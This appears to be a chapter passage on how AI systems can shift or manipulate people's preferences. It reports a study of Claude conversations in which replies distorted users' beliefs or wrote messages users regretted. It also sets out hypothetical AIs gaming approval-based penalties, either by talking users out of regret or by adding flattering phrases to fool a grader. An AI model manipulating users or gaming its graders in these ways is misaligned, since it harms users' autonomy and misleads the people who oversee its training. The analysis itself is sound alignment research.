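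One compromise is to measure how much the woman values a walk several times before the robot first visits, then adjust that figure only by the change seen in similar people whom no robot has visited. If the average value those people place on a walk falls from 6 to 5 over the winter, the designer would lower the woman's figure to 5 as well. Each afternoon indoors would then count as a loss of 1, and the robot couldn't reduce that loss by talking to her. This is a practical estimate of natural preference shift, but it would stop working if robots visited everyone, because there would be nobody to compare her with.

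### Approval of conversations that may mislead

Companies often learn what users want by asking them afterwards. A chatbot's user can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the company can use those ratings in training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such approval reflects users' interests, using people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The four researchers work at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

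They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her, without her noticing, to rank economic needs above nature. It might also draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. In each case she can still object to the project, so a capability-based penalty could miss the harm. This kind of disempowerment differs from the loss of influence that Yang and colleagues measured in bits.

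A transcript seldom reveals a user's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will disempower the user. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. They also looked for users who let Claude make their moral judgements or decisions that depended on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

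The main sample contained 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to users' value judgements and actions each occurred at a rate of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 cases a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

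The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Many had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something later may never return to say so.

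To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. This was true of the risks to beliefs, value judgements and actions alike. Where there were signs of actual harm, the results diverged:

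| What the conversation showed | Thumbs-up rate compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| User had adopted a distorted belief | Higher |
| User had made a value judgement that was not her own | Substantially lower |
| User had acted against her values | Substantially lower |

Regret probably explains the difference. The researchers often identified the last two groups by users' expressions of regret, whereas most users with distorted beliefs still held those beliefs.

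### What approval would do to a harm penalty

Suppose a designer based a harm penalty on the share of users who later disapproved. On these figures, the average penalty would be smaller for conversations that left users with false beliefs than for conversations in general. It would be larger for advice that users regretted, as it should be. But an AI could reduce that part of the penalty either by giving better advice or by keeping people from regretting bad advice. If 40 of 100 users regretted sending a message, and the AI persuaded 20 of them that sending it had been right, its penalty would halve. The designer would in effect be using final reward, the objective that did worst with Bob.

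The ratings don't prove that users preferred the misleading answers to honest ones. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Someone who brings a grievance to a chatbot may be grateful for any sympathetic response, including one that gently questions their account. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so more generous ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones don't fully explain it. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the study covers only one company's chatbot.

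A second experiment came closer to comparing different replies in the same situation. Companies train a preference model to predict which response people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues had an AI write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among them. Letting it choose from more replies did not change the rate of disempowering ones much.

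So the preference model's scores didn't show the clear leaning found in users' ratings, but they didn't discourage disempowering replies either. To discourage them, a designer would have to add a separate penalty. That penalty could fail if it relied on a grader like the AI that graded these replies, which sometimes gave identical advice a better grade when the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". An AI trained against that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

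Even a perfect comparison of ratings wouldn't fully solve the problem. A company could supply the missing counterfactual by randomly assigning users to a chatbot that confirmed their suspicions or one that questioned them. But each group would rate its chatbot after the conversation, when the first group's beliefs had already changed. The designer can check false beliefs against the facts, but judging changed values requires a record of what people cared about beforehand or a standard that doesn't depend on their preferences.

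### Standards that do not depend on one person's wishes

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour such a standard. They argue that preferences change too much, and depend too much on context, to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. In their view, an AI should instead follow norms suited to its social role, and everyone with a stake should help negotiate them. Medicine already works partly in this way. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors could disempower patients, because they control access to drugs and shape patients' understanding of their own health. The profession responds by training doctors in ethics and making patients' autonomy a central principle.

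Residents and a delivery company could agree, for instance, that robots must not try to talk people out of using their own doors. The robot couldn't weaken that rule by persuading one woman, because the rule doesn't refer to what she wants. It would also cover persuasion that leaves the door unblocked, which a capability-based penalty misses. But the rule wouldn't reflect how much a daily walk matters to her, and somebody would have to decide what counts as talking her out of it. An AI that talked to millions of people might also influence the negotiations over such rules. The rule would probably work best alongside a penalty based on earlier preferences, which can measure the size of a loss the robot has caused.

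*Constructive Alignment* keeps preferences but adds limits on how an AI may change them. It criticises ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes, so the rule would often recommend it. Since AI systems inevitably influence people, it argues, designers should decide which kinds of influence to allow. Besides capping the size and speed of any shift, it proposes four further requirements:

- The AI should not set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values too much against one another.
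- At the end, she should still endorse what happened.
- The AI should not make her more mistaken about facts that shape her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The requirement about facts would catch cases that users' approval misses, such as a chatbot that confirms someone's belief in a plot against him. The other requirements protect people less well from skilful persuasion. For example, the robot can put the woman off winter walks using only true stories about icy pavements. If the robot is thorough, staying in fits both her goals and her values, and she endorses the result. That endorsement comes from her later self, so it has the same weakness as final reward. Her door also stays open while the robot is only talking. The cap on influence is then the main protection left, and *Constructive Alignment* leaves its size for others to decide.

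It also admits that a cap measured against no intervention can be wrong when someone's existing preferences reflect harm, as with addiction, discrimination or violence. An AI that helped a heavy drinker to stop wanting alcohol might reach the cap before he recovered. Raising the cap for him means deciding that losing this desire would be an improvement. The drinker could make that decision himself by asking for help in advance, like the smoker who asks an AI to put her off cigarettes. The woman at the door has not asked, so the cap for her could be close to zero.
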